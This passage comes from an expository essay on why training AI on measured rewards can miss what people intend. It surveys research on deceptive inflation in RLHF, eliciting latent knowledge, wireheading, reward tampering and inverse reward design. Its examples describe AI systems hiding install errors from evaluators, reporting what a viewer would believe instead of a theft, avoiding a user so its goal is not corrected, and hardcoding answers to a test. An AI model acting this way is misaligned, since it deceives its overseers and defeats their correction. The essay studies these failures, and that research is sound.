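Demski adds that people can have good reason to trust another judge over themselves. Most people would trust an outstanding psychiatrist to judge how depressed somebody is, even if their own impression differed. So the system's estimates don't have to match the evaluator's, but she needs some reason to believe they are accurate.

People write wills, whose effects they will never see. A sceptic might argue that people value only their own estimates, and care about the truth because illusions tend to break down. That does not explain why they write wills, though it is a reasonable account of why somebody would want to know that a cheerful friend is secretly unhappy, since the friend may admit it later.

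### Rewards computed from pictures

Wiser evaluators would not solve the problem if they still had to judge by images. In *What You See Isn't Always What You Want*, Alex Turner imagines a reward function that takes the current image from an agent's camera and returns the rating that a moral and intelligent person would give it after long thought. Even this person can't say whether a completely black image is good, because that depends on what else is going on. An image of people dying may be real or the work of a skilled photo editor. If the states $s_1$ and $s_2$ produce the same observation, so that $O(s_1) = O(s_2)$, then any reward of the form $r(O(s))$ is the same in both, however much the states differ in value.

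Turner then considers an agent that receives more reward the more blue pixels its camera records. Its designer might expect it to look at blue objects, but it could get more reward by showing itself a solid blue image forever. Whether it can do this depends on its environment. A comment on Turner's essay gives the example of an agent meant to gather all the blue blocks in a room. Rewarding it for seeing blue might work very well if it can only pick up and move blocks, but not if it also has a brush and some blue paint.

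Optimising the cleaning robot's camera score would lead to cleaning if the owner nailed down the rug and put the camera out of the robot's reach. The reward function is the same before and after these changes, so its designer can't tell whether it is good without knowing what the agent can do. The changes work for a weak robot in a simple room, but they require the owner to anticipate every other way of producing a good picture.

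Turner no longer endorses the essay, because he came to think that rewards shape what a system learns but do not specify a goal for it. His change of mind bears on whether a trained agent would seek out blue images, but a reward computed from an image still cannot distinguish between two states that look the same.

The essay's argument applies to rewards based on what an agent sees at one or a few moments. Turner exempted methods in which people compare whole sequences of behaviour, because the same blue image can then count as good or bad depending on how the agent obtained it. But the people comparing the sequences have to see how the agent obtained the image.

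### Ratings from people who see only part

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which AI companies use to train chatbots, relies on such comparisons. People look at two samples of a system's behaviour and choose the better one. A program then fits a return function $G$, which assigns a total value to each whole sequence of states, and training favours behaviour with a high return. The usual model of the evaluator gives the probability that she prefers sequence $\vec{s}$ to sequence $\vec{s}'$ as

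$$P(\vec{s} \succ \vec{s}') = \sigma\big(\beta\,(G(\vec{s}) - G(\vec{s}'))\big),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability and $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks the better one. If she sees everything, enough comparisons determine $G$ up to an added constant, and this is all that training needs to find the best policy.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies an evaluator who sees only part of what happens. She forms a belief about the rest and prefers the sequence with the higher expected return under that belief. Standard RLHF treats her choices as if she had seen everything. If each state always produces the same observation, RLHF therefore selects the policy that maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$, the average return the evaluator believes she is getting, rather than $J$, the average return she actually gets.

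In their main example, an assistant installs software and the evaluator reads the log. The assistant first installs the drivers for a graphics card, which is worth 1 point. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs run calculations on the card. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also add an instruction that suppresses error messages, so that a failed installation leaves no trace in the log. Suppose that hiding a failure subtracts 1 more point.

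If the log reports only the drivers, either the assistant stopped there, for a return of 1, or it hid a failure, for a return of −5. An evaluator who thinks these are equally likely values the log at −2. A visible failure has a return of −4, so hiding it raises the return she estimates by 2. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the averages are as follows.

| After installing the drivers, the assistant | True return | Return the evaluator believes she gets |
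|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 |
| tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

Training on an evaluator's ratings selects the assistant that hides errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. It occurs when the evaluator overestimates a policy's results more than she overestimates those of the best policy, and the policy also looks better to her than the best one does. Their definition doesn't require the assistant to intend anything, or even to have an internal representation of the evaluator.

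A more suspicious evaluator would avoid this failure. With these numbers, she rates logging errors above hiding them once she thinks the probability of a hidden failure is above five sixths. But suspicion can cause a different failure. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, and she is 90 percent sure that a log mentioning only the drivers conceals a failure. The best policy is now to stop without trying CUDA, which returns 1, but her suspicion leads her to value the resulting log at −4.4. Trying CUDA and logging any error returns −2.5 on average, which she estimates correctly. Training therefore selects the policy of trying CUDA and logging errors, even though its average return is 3.5 lower than that of stopping.

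Lang and colleagues use the term overjustification for when a policy gives up true value so that the evaluator will underestimate it less. They compare it to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser going through last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

They prove that at least one of the two failures occurs whenever the policy that looks best is not truly best and the truly best policy does not look best. The reason is short. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates a policy's returns, and $E^-$ the average amount by which she underestimates them. Then

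$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + E^+(\pi) - E^-(\pi).$$

A policy that is worse than the best one but looks better to the evaluator has a lower $J$ and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$. Its $E^+ - E^-$ must therefore be larger, so the evaluator overestimates it more or underestimates it less. In the table, hiding errors lowers true return by 0.5 and raises overestimation by 1.5.

The theorem shows what kind of mistake the ratings will reward, but not how often this happens in practice. For evidence from real language models, Lang and colleagues cite other experiments, including some by Wen and colleagues, in which training on ratings from people with limited time or information produced deceptive behaviour. They also describe an unrealistic case with no gap, in which the evaluator knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly about its effects, so she can work out its expected return without looking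 at the log.

### What remains when the evaluator's view is known

One remedy is to tell the learning program what the evaluator sees and what she will believe on seeing it. Lang and colleagues write these beliefs as a matrix $\mathbf{B}$, which converts the true returns $G$ into the returns she expects after each possible observation. Her choices then reveal $\mathbf{B}G$, up to an added constant. A different return function $\tilde{G}$ fits all her choices exactly when

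$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c \quad \text{with} \quad \mathbf{B}G' = 0,$$

where $c$ is a constant and $G'$ must itself be a return function that some assignment of rewards to states could produce. They call the set of all such $G'$ the ambiguity.

The software example has this kind of ambiguity. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, and the true return is 11 either way. Suppose the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely when she sees that log. Her choices then show only that the two returns average 11. She would make the same choices if the return were 1 for success with error messages on and 21 for success with them off. A program that chose those values would train the assistant to hide errors, even with a perfect model of her beliefs.

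More ratings would not help, because the evaluator never sees the difference. In a discussion of his blog post about the paper, also called *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang agrees with a commenter that the problem would remain even if the designers already knew the return function over everything she could observe.

Lang and colleagues tried both methods in four small simulated cases. Standard RLHF chose the wrong policy in all four. The version that modelled the evaluator's limited view chose correctly in three, though they attribute one of these successes to luck, since the ratings did not determine the answer. In the fourth case, it still chose a policy that hid errors. They also prove that where there is no ambiguity, as in one of their examples, a small mistake in the model of the evaluator's beliefs causes only a small mistake in the inferred returns.

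Later work has extended the 2024 result. *RLHS* (2025) argues that the same problem arises whether evaluators can't see what happened or have to predict what will happen, as when someone rates advice before finding out how it turns out. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* gives a general condition under which the ambiguity disappears. Roughly, the evaluator's beliefs across all the observations must cover every combination of relevant features that the environment allows. It also concedes that nobody can model real people's beliefs precisely, or even list the features that people use. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, similarly object that designers have to specify these beliefs by hand and that the results do not carry over to open-ended tasks.

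### The diamond in the vault

If a system knows more than its evaluator, the evaluator could ask it what happened. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, explains why it is hard to train a system to answer such questions truthfully. Its best-known example is a vault containing a diamond.

A model predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and a planning program searches for actions whose predicted video looks good. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show that it is still there. The predictor may represent the theft internally, because this helps it predict the video, but the video does not show the theft.

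The designers therefore add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They train it on situations that people understand well enough to answer the questions themselves. Two different reporters would answer every training question correctly. One, a direct translator, reports what the predictor represents about the diamond. The other, a human simulator, works out what the video will show and gives the answer that a person watching it would believe.

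| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the vault | a diamond | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | an empty vault | no | no |
| A thief takes it and hacks the camera | a diamond | no | yes |

Training on the first two rows can't distinguish between these reporters, just as rewards could not distinguish between owners with different intentions. The designers could add hacked cameras to the training data, but a person who doesn't know about the hack will give "yes" as the correct answer. Training would then penalise the direct translator for telling the truth. If every answer in the training data were correct, that penalty would disappear. But as Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out, training still wouldn't favour reporting the truth over reporting what the questioner believes,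 as long as the two agree.

The problem is how to translate between two models of the world, the predictor's and the person's. *Prizes for ELK proposals* explains why a search for any translation that works may find the wrong one. One wrong translation is the human simulator, which translates every observable detail correctly but misses the theft because it fills in the hidden facts by reasoning as the person would.

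One strategy in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* was to reward reporters that respond to what is actually happening. The diamond might be safe in one world and stolen in another, with identical videos of both. The human simulator would give the same answers in each world, so a reporter whose answers differ must be using information that isn't in the videos. But a reporter that reacted to some unrelated difference between the worlds would also give different answers, without revealing where the diamond was.

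Researchers have also looked for the truth in a model's internal activity. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) describes the aim as finding patterns in that activity that indicate the truth even when the model's output is false, and reading them with a simple classifier called a probe. Nobody had solved the general problem when Lang and colleagues wrote about it in 2024.

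### Might the system learn our concepts anyway?

The strongest reason for optimism is that human concepts may match real patterns in the world. Trees share many features, so an observer can learn a good deal about the others by examining one, and any capable learner has a reason to form the concept. Wentworth himself expects many human concepts to be natural in this sense. In the discussion below Turner's essay, one commenter cites OpenAI's "sentiment neuron" as an early sign of this. This single unit tracked whether a review was favourable, although its network was trained only to predict text. Language models now provide much better evidence, since they learn from human writing and usually understand what people mean by ordinary requests.

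If this is right, the translation problem is much easier. A preference for simple hypotheses would help the owner, and the designers could pick out a concept such as "a clean room" with a few examples instead of defining it.

Even if "diamond" is a natural concept for a system to learn, that would not determine which of the two reporters in the vault example training produces. "What a person watching this video would believe" is also a natural concept, especially for a system that has learned from human writing. A system could have excellent concepts of both diamonds and human beliefs, and its training data could still fit a reporter that uses either one. The designers would have to know which of the system's internal variables they had selected.

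Some of a system's concepts may also fail to match people's. Many psychologists think that depression is a set of problems that reinforce one another, with no single underlying condition. A system that represented these problems separately might have no single variable for the depression that people want to reduce. Even concepts that usually match can differ in unusual cases. The same commenter worries that a system maximising the number of diamonds might find strange objects that fit its concept of a diamond but not a person's, much as tiny changes to a picture can fool an image classifier. He thinks researchers' progress against such tricks is a reason for hope.

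Wentworth gives the example of a system that has been trained to maximise how often he presses a button, and that pursues exactly that goal. He promises to press the button in return for the design of a fusion power generator. The system may know exactly what he means, including that he wants the generator to be safe, but it can still earn the press with a design whose side effects he is unlikely to notice until after he has pressed the button.

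## Treating the reward as evidence instead of the target

A designer could build a robot that aims at whatever its owner wants and uses the camera scores only as clues to what that is. Such a robot has motivational access to the intended objective by design, but it still has to work out what that objective is from imperfect clues.

### A robot that is unsure what its owner wants

Suppose the cleaning robot considers three hypotheses about what its owner wants: a clean room, no visible dirt, or a high number from the camera. It gives these the probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, which add up to 1.

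| Action | "Room clean" | "No visible dirt" | "High number" | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the dirt | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Clean the room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Hide the dirt under a rug | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.95 | $0.95 - 0.75p_1$ |
| Cover the lens | 0 | 0 | 1 | $p_3$ |

Covering the lens does not help an owner who wants no visible dirt, because anyone who walks into the room will still see the dirt.

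Cleaning beats hiding when $0.95 - 0.75p_1$ is below 0.9, that is, when $p_1$ is above 1/15, or about 7 percent. It beats covering the lens when $p_3$ is below 0.9. So a robot that gives the hypotheses probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 still cleans, even though it gives most of the probability to the third hypothesis, that its owner only wants a high number.

This small amount of doubt is enough only because cleaning does well under every hypothesis. If the robot cleaned less well, so that cleaning was worth 0.6 in all three columns, it would clean only when $p_1$ was above about 0.47 and $p_3$ was below 0.6.

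The camera scores fit all three hypotheses equally well, so the probabilities have to come from somewhere else. A robot that starts with probabilities of 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05 hides the dirt, and it will keep hiding it no matter how many photographs the camera takes.

### Taking the reward at face value

Using rewards as evidence makes no difference if the agent believes every reward it receives. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that uses rewards to learn an unknown utility function $u$, which gives each state of the world a value. The agent wants states that are valuable according to the true $u$. If it assumes that rewards are always accurate, then after receiving a reward of $r$ in state $s$ it concludes that $s$ is worth exactly $r$:

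$$\sum_u C(u \mid s, r)\,u(s) = r,$$

where $C(u \mid s,r)$ is the probability it now gives to $u$. Its estimate of how valuable an action will be is therefore the same as its estimate of the reward, and it behaves exactly like a reward maximiser. In the owner's room it would cover the lens and conclude from the score of 1.0 that she places the highest possible value on a covered lens.

Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to let the agent take an action only if two predictions of the reward agree, one based on its knowledge of how the world works and the other on its beliefs about what people value. The cleaning robot knows enough about cameras to be certain that a covered lens will produce 1.0. But its beliefs about the owner give a probability of only $p_3$ that a covered lens is worth 1.0. The predictions disagree, so the robot may not cover the lens. Everitt and Hutter compare such an action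 to looking in the fridge for milk while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes.

With this rule, the designers don't have to list all the ways of tampering with a sensor, but they do have to give the agent initial beliefs about what people value, and those beliefs have to match its reward predictions in ordinary situations. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to do this reliably. They also assume that the person giving the rewards sees the true state of the world, so their result doesn't cover cases where the agent hides something from that person, such as dirt under the rug.

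### Inverse reward design

A reward function is also evidence because somebody chose it for a reason. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an imaginary engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. Her reward function works well in tests on maps of dirt paths and lawns. Once deployed, the robot encounters lava. Alice never thought about lava, so her reward function gives it an arbitrary value, and a robot that optimises the function as written may drive into it.

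If Alice's function had included a large penalty for lava, the robot would have behaved the same way on all her test maps, so the function she did write is no evidence that she doesn't mind lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to ordinary conversation. "Some of the apples are red" usually suggests that some are not, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. Similarly, the robot should interpret Alice's function by considering why she chose it over others.

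In their model, a reward function is a list of weights $w$ on the features $\phi(\xi)$ of a route $\xi$, such as how much grass it crosses. Alice writes the weights $\tilde{w}$, while $w^*$ are the weights that would express what she wants. If $\tilde{M}$ is the environment she had in mind, then

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\; \mathbb{E}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \;\big|\; \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M})\big]\Big).$$

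The expression in square brackets describes how well a robot's routes score on the weights Alice really wants when the robot follows her written weights in her test environment. The better those routes score, the more likely she was to write $\tilde{w}$. The number $\beta$ measures how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible $w^*$, given what she wrote.

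Suppose the cleaning robot's owner chose the camera score after trying it in a room without a rug, with the camera out of reach. In that room, the score is an equally good choice under all three hypotheses about what she wants, so her choice leaves their probabilities unchanged. If each starts at one third, the average values are 0.9 for cleaning, 0.7 for hiding and 0.33 for covering the lens, so the robot cleans. The method gives the robot a reason to doubt the score in situations the owner never tested, but it doesn't supply the initial probabilities.

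Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on simulated grid maps. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 5 percent lava. In the harder versions, the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers for each square, which varied with the terrain. A robot using inverse reward design entered lava less often than one that optimised the reward as written. Both did worse when the reward depended on a program that classified every square as dirt, grass or target, because the program could mistake lava for the target. In another version, two sensors gave matching readings for the target during training but different readings on lava. The robot using inverse reward design went to the target that both sensors identified.

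The inference alone did not make the robot cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising average reward over many possible reward functions is the same as maximising a single function, their mean. If a robot thinks crossing lava is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, the mean is 0, and it will cross the lava to save a few steps. The researchers therefore had the robot sample possible reward functions and plan for the worst of them. This also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold. They expect asking the designer further questions to work better.

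The experiments involved no human designers. The model treats Alice's errors as independent slips, although people also make systematic mistakes. For the method to work, the robot's hypotheses must also include something close to the true reward function. If the robot described terrain only by its colour values, a weighted sum of those values probably couldn't express what Alice wants.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

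People's actions are also evidence of what they want. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a person's behaviour, usually by assuming that the behaviour is nearly optimal for that reward. A robot that watches a woman's morning routine can infer that she wants coffee. It should then help her get coffee rather than try to get coffee for itself.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modelled the problem of learning what a human wants as a game between a human and a robot, also called an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter $\theta$ that represents what the human wants. At the start, $\theta$ is drawn at random from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees its value. Because they share the reward, the human has a reason to teach the robot about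 $\theta$, and the robot has a reason to learn.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives an example in which a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.52. If the human considered only her own output, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that initially considered every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 equally likely would conclude that she prefers paperclips, probably by a wide margin, and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04, but a robot that infers she values the two about equally makes 50 of each, worth 50. Acting as an expert would alone is therefore not always the best way to teach the robot.

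The example also shows how much the robot has to know about the human. Two paperclips mean something different from someone who is trying to teach the robot than from someone who is ignoring it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) states explicitly that how the robot should revise its beliefs after the human acts depends on her whole policy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else.

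Researchers have since made these games much easier to solve. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational. *AssistanceZero* (2025) handled about $10^{400}$ possible goals, where earlier experiments had used about ten or fewer. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for both players to learn near-optimal strategies over repeated rounds. But in *AssistanceZero*, as in the 2016 game, the distribution over possible goals is fixed in advance. A better algorithm makes better use of that distribution, but the designer still has to decide what to put in it.

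*The Specification Trap* (2025) contains a more basic objection. An assistance game treats the robot as uncertain about which utility function the human has, but assumes that she has one. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. If he was right, a woman who cares about both a tidy house and her children's freedom to play may have no fixed rate at which she would trade one for the other, in which case the robot would be estimating a $\theta$ that doesn't exist.

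### Rewards in people and animals

The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026), in the talk *Evidentialism about Reward*, proposes that natural rewards already work as evidence. He starts from temporal-difference learning, a standard model of how animals learn. When an animal moves from situation $s$ to situation $s'$ and receives a reward of $r$, it changes its estimate $V(s)$ by

$$\delta = [r + V(s')] - V(s),$$

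the difference between what it found and what it expected. A mouse that hears a sound and then gets cheese raises its estimate of the sound. Here $r$ has two jobs: it teaches the animal, and it is also what the animal is trying to get.

De Font-Reaulx thinks that people's innate signals from food, sex and pain are evidence of a hidden quantity, "basic value", which the mind tries to estimate and increase. If the signals were what people ultimately wanted, science and love would only be means to them, and the best life would consist of pressing a button that produces them. If people instead wanted only the goals they acquire during life, it would be hard to explain how they acquire them, since learning a goal seems to require a target already. He compares his view to sight, in which a person uses signals from her retina to perceive how far away an object is, but does not perceive the retina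 itself. Reasoning can also change the estimate without any new reward, as when someone who wants a donut reads that it has 600 calories and wants it less.

An agent like this learns what is valuable only if its model is correct and the evidence is not systematically misleading. If basic value is healthy eating and the signal is sugar, the agent's estimates never reach the truth. The owner's camera also gives systematically misleading evidence, even if nobody tampers with it, because it gives a high score whenever the dirt is under the rug.

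De Font-Reaulx argues that a rational agent of this kind would not tamper with its rewards, because doing so would create misleading evidence about its own target. That follows only if the agent can recognise the evidence as misleading. An agent that takes rewards at face value also treats them as evidence, but Everitt and Hutter proved that it tampers with them.

### Protecting the reward function

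Another proposal keeps the reward function as the target but removes a motive for changing it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) explain it in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* with a small grid world where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds. Two settings, one for rocks and one for diamonds, determine whether each object earns +1 or −1, and the agent can switch a setting by stepping on it. The settings are wrong at first and reward rocks, but the user will correct them if the agent passes by.

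An ordinary reward maximiser switches both settings to +1 and collects everything. An agent that uses current-reward-function optimisation judges every future state by the reward function it has now. If $\Theta_t$ stands for the settings at time $t$, then at time $k$ it maximises

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k) \quad \text{instead of} \quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t).$$

Changing the settings later does nothing to raise the total on the left directly.

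However, such an agent may still have an incentive to protect its settings. If it foresees that new settings would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and gathers rocks. If it plans as though it would always keep its present goal, it has no incentive to avoid the user, so the user corrects it and it gathers diamonds. Everitt and colleagues derive these results under assumptions that can fail, such as that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption would fail if an agent changed its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate.

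When the agent does gather diamonds, it does so because the user told it to. Current-reward-function optimisation only removed its motive for interfering. A cleaning robot built this way would have no reason to rewrite its scoring program, but the program would still score photographs and give 1.0 to a picture of a clean room. Everitt and colleagues treat tampering with the information that reaches a reward function as a separate problem.

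Some agents learn the intended reward function directly, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Such an agent needs a likelihood function, which gives the probability of each piece of feedback under each possible intention. The designer has to specify this function, because the agent never observes the intended rewards and so can't learn it from its data.

Alternatively, the agent could predict what its reward function would have become if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy, such as going to the user and waiting there. The agent can learn to make this prediction from experience, because the prediction is about what the user would do rather than what she wants. But for the same reason, the agent will repeat any mistake the user would have made.

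### Telling preferences from mistakes

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives the main argument that an agent cannot work out how people's behaviour relates to their wishes just by watching them, however long it watches. The paper models a person as a reward function $R$, which expresses what she wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all her skills, biases and bad habits. Her behaviour is the policy $\pi = p(R)$. The agent sees $\pi$ and has to work out both $p$ and $R$.

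Inferring what the owner wants is easiest when the agent knows her policy perfectly. Suppose it does, and that she sweeps her floor every evening and never lifts the rug. The following explanations all fit everything she does or ever would do.

| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| A clean room, including under the rug | Fairly well, but she forgets the rug |
| Nothing at all | She sweeps the visible floor whatever she wants |
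| To perform exactly the actions she performs | Perfectly |
| To avoid exactly those actions | As badly as possible |
| A dirty room | Like the first planner, but working against her own aims |

Every reward function fits a person's behaviour $\pi$ if it is paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. By the No Free Lunch theorem for corrupted rewards, an agent that makes no further assumptions can be left with at least half of the worst possible regret.

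The usual response to a result like this is to prefer explanations that a short computer program can express. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this preference doesn't solve the problem:

1. Running any planner $p$ on its reward function $R$ produces the policy $\pi$. A program for the pair therefore becomes a program for $\pi$ with one short extra instruction, so no pair can be much simpler than $\pi$ itself.

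2. A program for $\pi$ also needs only a few extra instructions to produce the three odd explanations in the middle of the table. For example, the perfect planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and its reward function gives 1 to whatever $\pi$ does and 0 to everything else.

3. These three explanations are therefore almost as simple as any explanation can be.

4. For any planner $p$, define a reversed planner by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then $(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$. The owner who wants a clean room and the one who wants a dirty room and works against herself behave identically, and their explanations differ by little more than two minus signs.

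"Almost as simple" means within a constant that depends on the programming language. Even a modest constant can matter a lot under a simplicity prior. The result about reversal is more robust, because writing two minus signs takes very few bits in any ordinary programming language.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the three odd ones. They argue that it has to specify the size of every bias, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate, and why the number has less effect on what they will pay for wine. It also has to settle what counts as a mistake, and people disagree about that between cultures, within them, and even with their own earlier answers. These are good reasons to believe the conjecture, though someone could still find a simpler theory of human error.

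People nevertheless judge each other's wishes and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, which link behaviour to wants and can't be learned from observation. For example, a designer might have the robot assume that when the owner says "I forgot the rug", she is reporting a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions will be enough for an agent to learn the rest from data.

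Writing a reward function is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to inverse reward design. In that model, the probability that Alice writes certain weights depends on the product of $\beta$ and $w^*$, which stays the same if both change sign. A competent designer is therefore indistinguishable from one who has the opposite wishes and reliably acts against them. Inverse reward design rules out the second designer by assuming that $\beta$ is positive, which is obviously sensible but is still a normative assumption.

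### Mistaking means for ends

Even a competent person's choices can be hard to interpret. Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them as a means to better health. In the first case, an assistant should cook more vegetables, and in the second it should look for healthier ice cream. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that even slightly confusing a person's means with their ends can do a lot of damage.

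The example has three states. An agent spends most of its time in a common state, worth 0. Each time it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ and reaches an intermediate state, worth $-1$. From there it can stay for any length of time or move to the goal, which is worth a large amount $M$ and returns it to the common state.

Suppose $M$ is 100 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01. An agent that always moves on earns a true reward of about 0.97 per step, the best possible average. Suppose also that the person rates the intermediate state +5 instead of −1 because they like seeing the agent get closer to the goal. Under these ratings, moving on earns about 1.03 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5. An agent that maximises the ratings therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 at every step, the worst possible average. Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens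 if the ratings include any fixed share of the value of getting closer, however small, once the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit.

The usual model behind RLHF assumes that people compare two clips of behaviour by adding up the rewards within each. But people may also favour a clip because it ends in a promising position. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people do this and the clips show single steps from the same state, a program trained on the comparisons learns how promising each state is and treats that as its reward. Collecting more comparisons doesn't correct the error, because it comes from the assumption used to interpret them.

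Marklund and colleagues find a real case in other researchers' earlier experiments on the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to use a ladder to reach a key, and the rewards it had learned from people were higher near the key. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The cleaning robot could fail in a similar way if its owner praised it whenever it fetched the vacuum cleaner, since it could do that repeatedly without cleaning anything. Marklund and colleagues' proofs cover only the three-state example, and they say their exact definition of mixing is probably too strict for real systems.

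### When the model of the evaluator is wrong

A mistaken model of the evaluator can turn helpful evidence into harmful evidence. Suppose the cleaning robot starts with probabilities of 0.5 for "room clean", 0.3 for "no visible dirt" and 0.2 for "high number". It hides the dirt under the rug once, as a test, and the owner looks at the photograph and says "great". She can't see the dirt, but the robot thinks she can. It therefore expects her to say "great" only 5 percent of the time if she wants a clean room, and 95 percent of the time otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the new probability that she wants a clean room is

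$$p_1 = \frac{0.5 \times 0.05}{0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.95} = 0.05.$$

This is below 1/15, so the robot now hides the dirt every day. A robot that knew what the owner could see would have expected "great" under all three hypotheses, so it would have kept $p_1$ at 0.5 and gone back to cleaning. The first robot had the right aim and reasoned correctly from its assumptions, but one compliment misled it.

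Skalse and Abate (2024) find in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild errors in a model of how people choose can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function. The usual models assume that people choose the best action, possibly with random slips. For example, a careless owner might pick the option she strongly prefers only 51 percent of the time. If she also has a slight habit of pressing the left-hand button, she may pick the other option 51 percent of the time instead, and a program that doesn't know about her habit will infer the opposite preference.

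Freedman and colleagues study mistakes about which options a person had, which can be catastrophic. For example, a robot that doesn't know its owner has no mop might conclude from her sweeping that she dislikes mopped floors.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reports a similar worst case but is more optimistic overall. Under certain assumptions, the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. In experiments with several human biases, the inferred reward consistently improved as the model came closer to real behaviour. Skalse and Abate object that the proof requires a single reward function to fit the data best, which is usually false. The cleaning robot, for example, has three hypotheses that fit the camera scores equally well. Better models of people are still useful, but this proof gives no guarantee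 in cases like the robot's, where one would be most useful.

### Is this still optimising a proxy?

A robot that maximises average value over its hypotheses is, at any given moment, maximising a single list of numbers. If each hypothesis has a probability of one third, the list is 0.1 for leaving the dirt, 0.9 for cleaning it, 0.7 for hiding it and 0.33 for covering the lens. These numbers are a proxy for what the owner wants. They rank one pair of actions differently from her, placing covering the lens above leaving the dirt. The camera scores rank four pairs differently from her.

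This proxy is better than the camera score because it changes when the robot learns something. Unlike a robot that only maximises its score, this robot has a reason to look for evidence the camera can't provide, such as the owner's opinion of the floor under the rug.

But the designer still decides which hypotheses the robot considers and how it interprets evidence. The robot can't use its data to correct a mistake in those decisions, because it relies on them to interpret all its data. Suppose the owner has a baby and cares more about quiet than about dirt, but none of the three hypotheses includes noise. If she shouts at the robot for vacuuming at midnight, it can only conclude that she cares less about a clean room than it had thought.

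## Understanding the intention and aiming at it

The cleaning robot started with almost no information about its owner apart from the camera's scores. Language models are in a very different position because they learn from human writing before anyone trains them on rewards. A model asked for a function to sort a list of names doesn't need a reward to infer that the function should also handle lists the user hasn't typed in yet.

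Informational access is therefore a much smaller problem for such a model. If understanding what people want were enough to make a system pursue it, the argument would barely apply to the AI systems people use most. The argument depends heavily on premise 3, that an optimiser of the measurement ranks actions by the measurement, whatever it believes about the intended objective.

### Stating, rewarding and aiming

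Suppose a program checks the sorting function by running it on three lists. The model can write a function that sorts any list, or one that recognises the three lists and returns the expected answers. Somebody who says that the model understands what the user wants may have any of these claims in mind:

1. The model can state the intention.
2. The training signal rewards serving the intention.
3. The trained policy aims at the intention.

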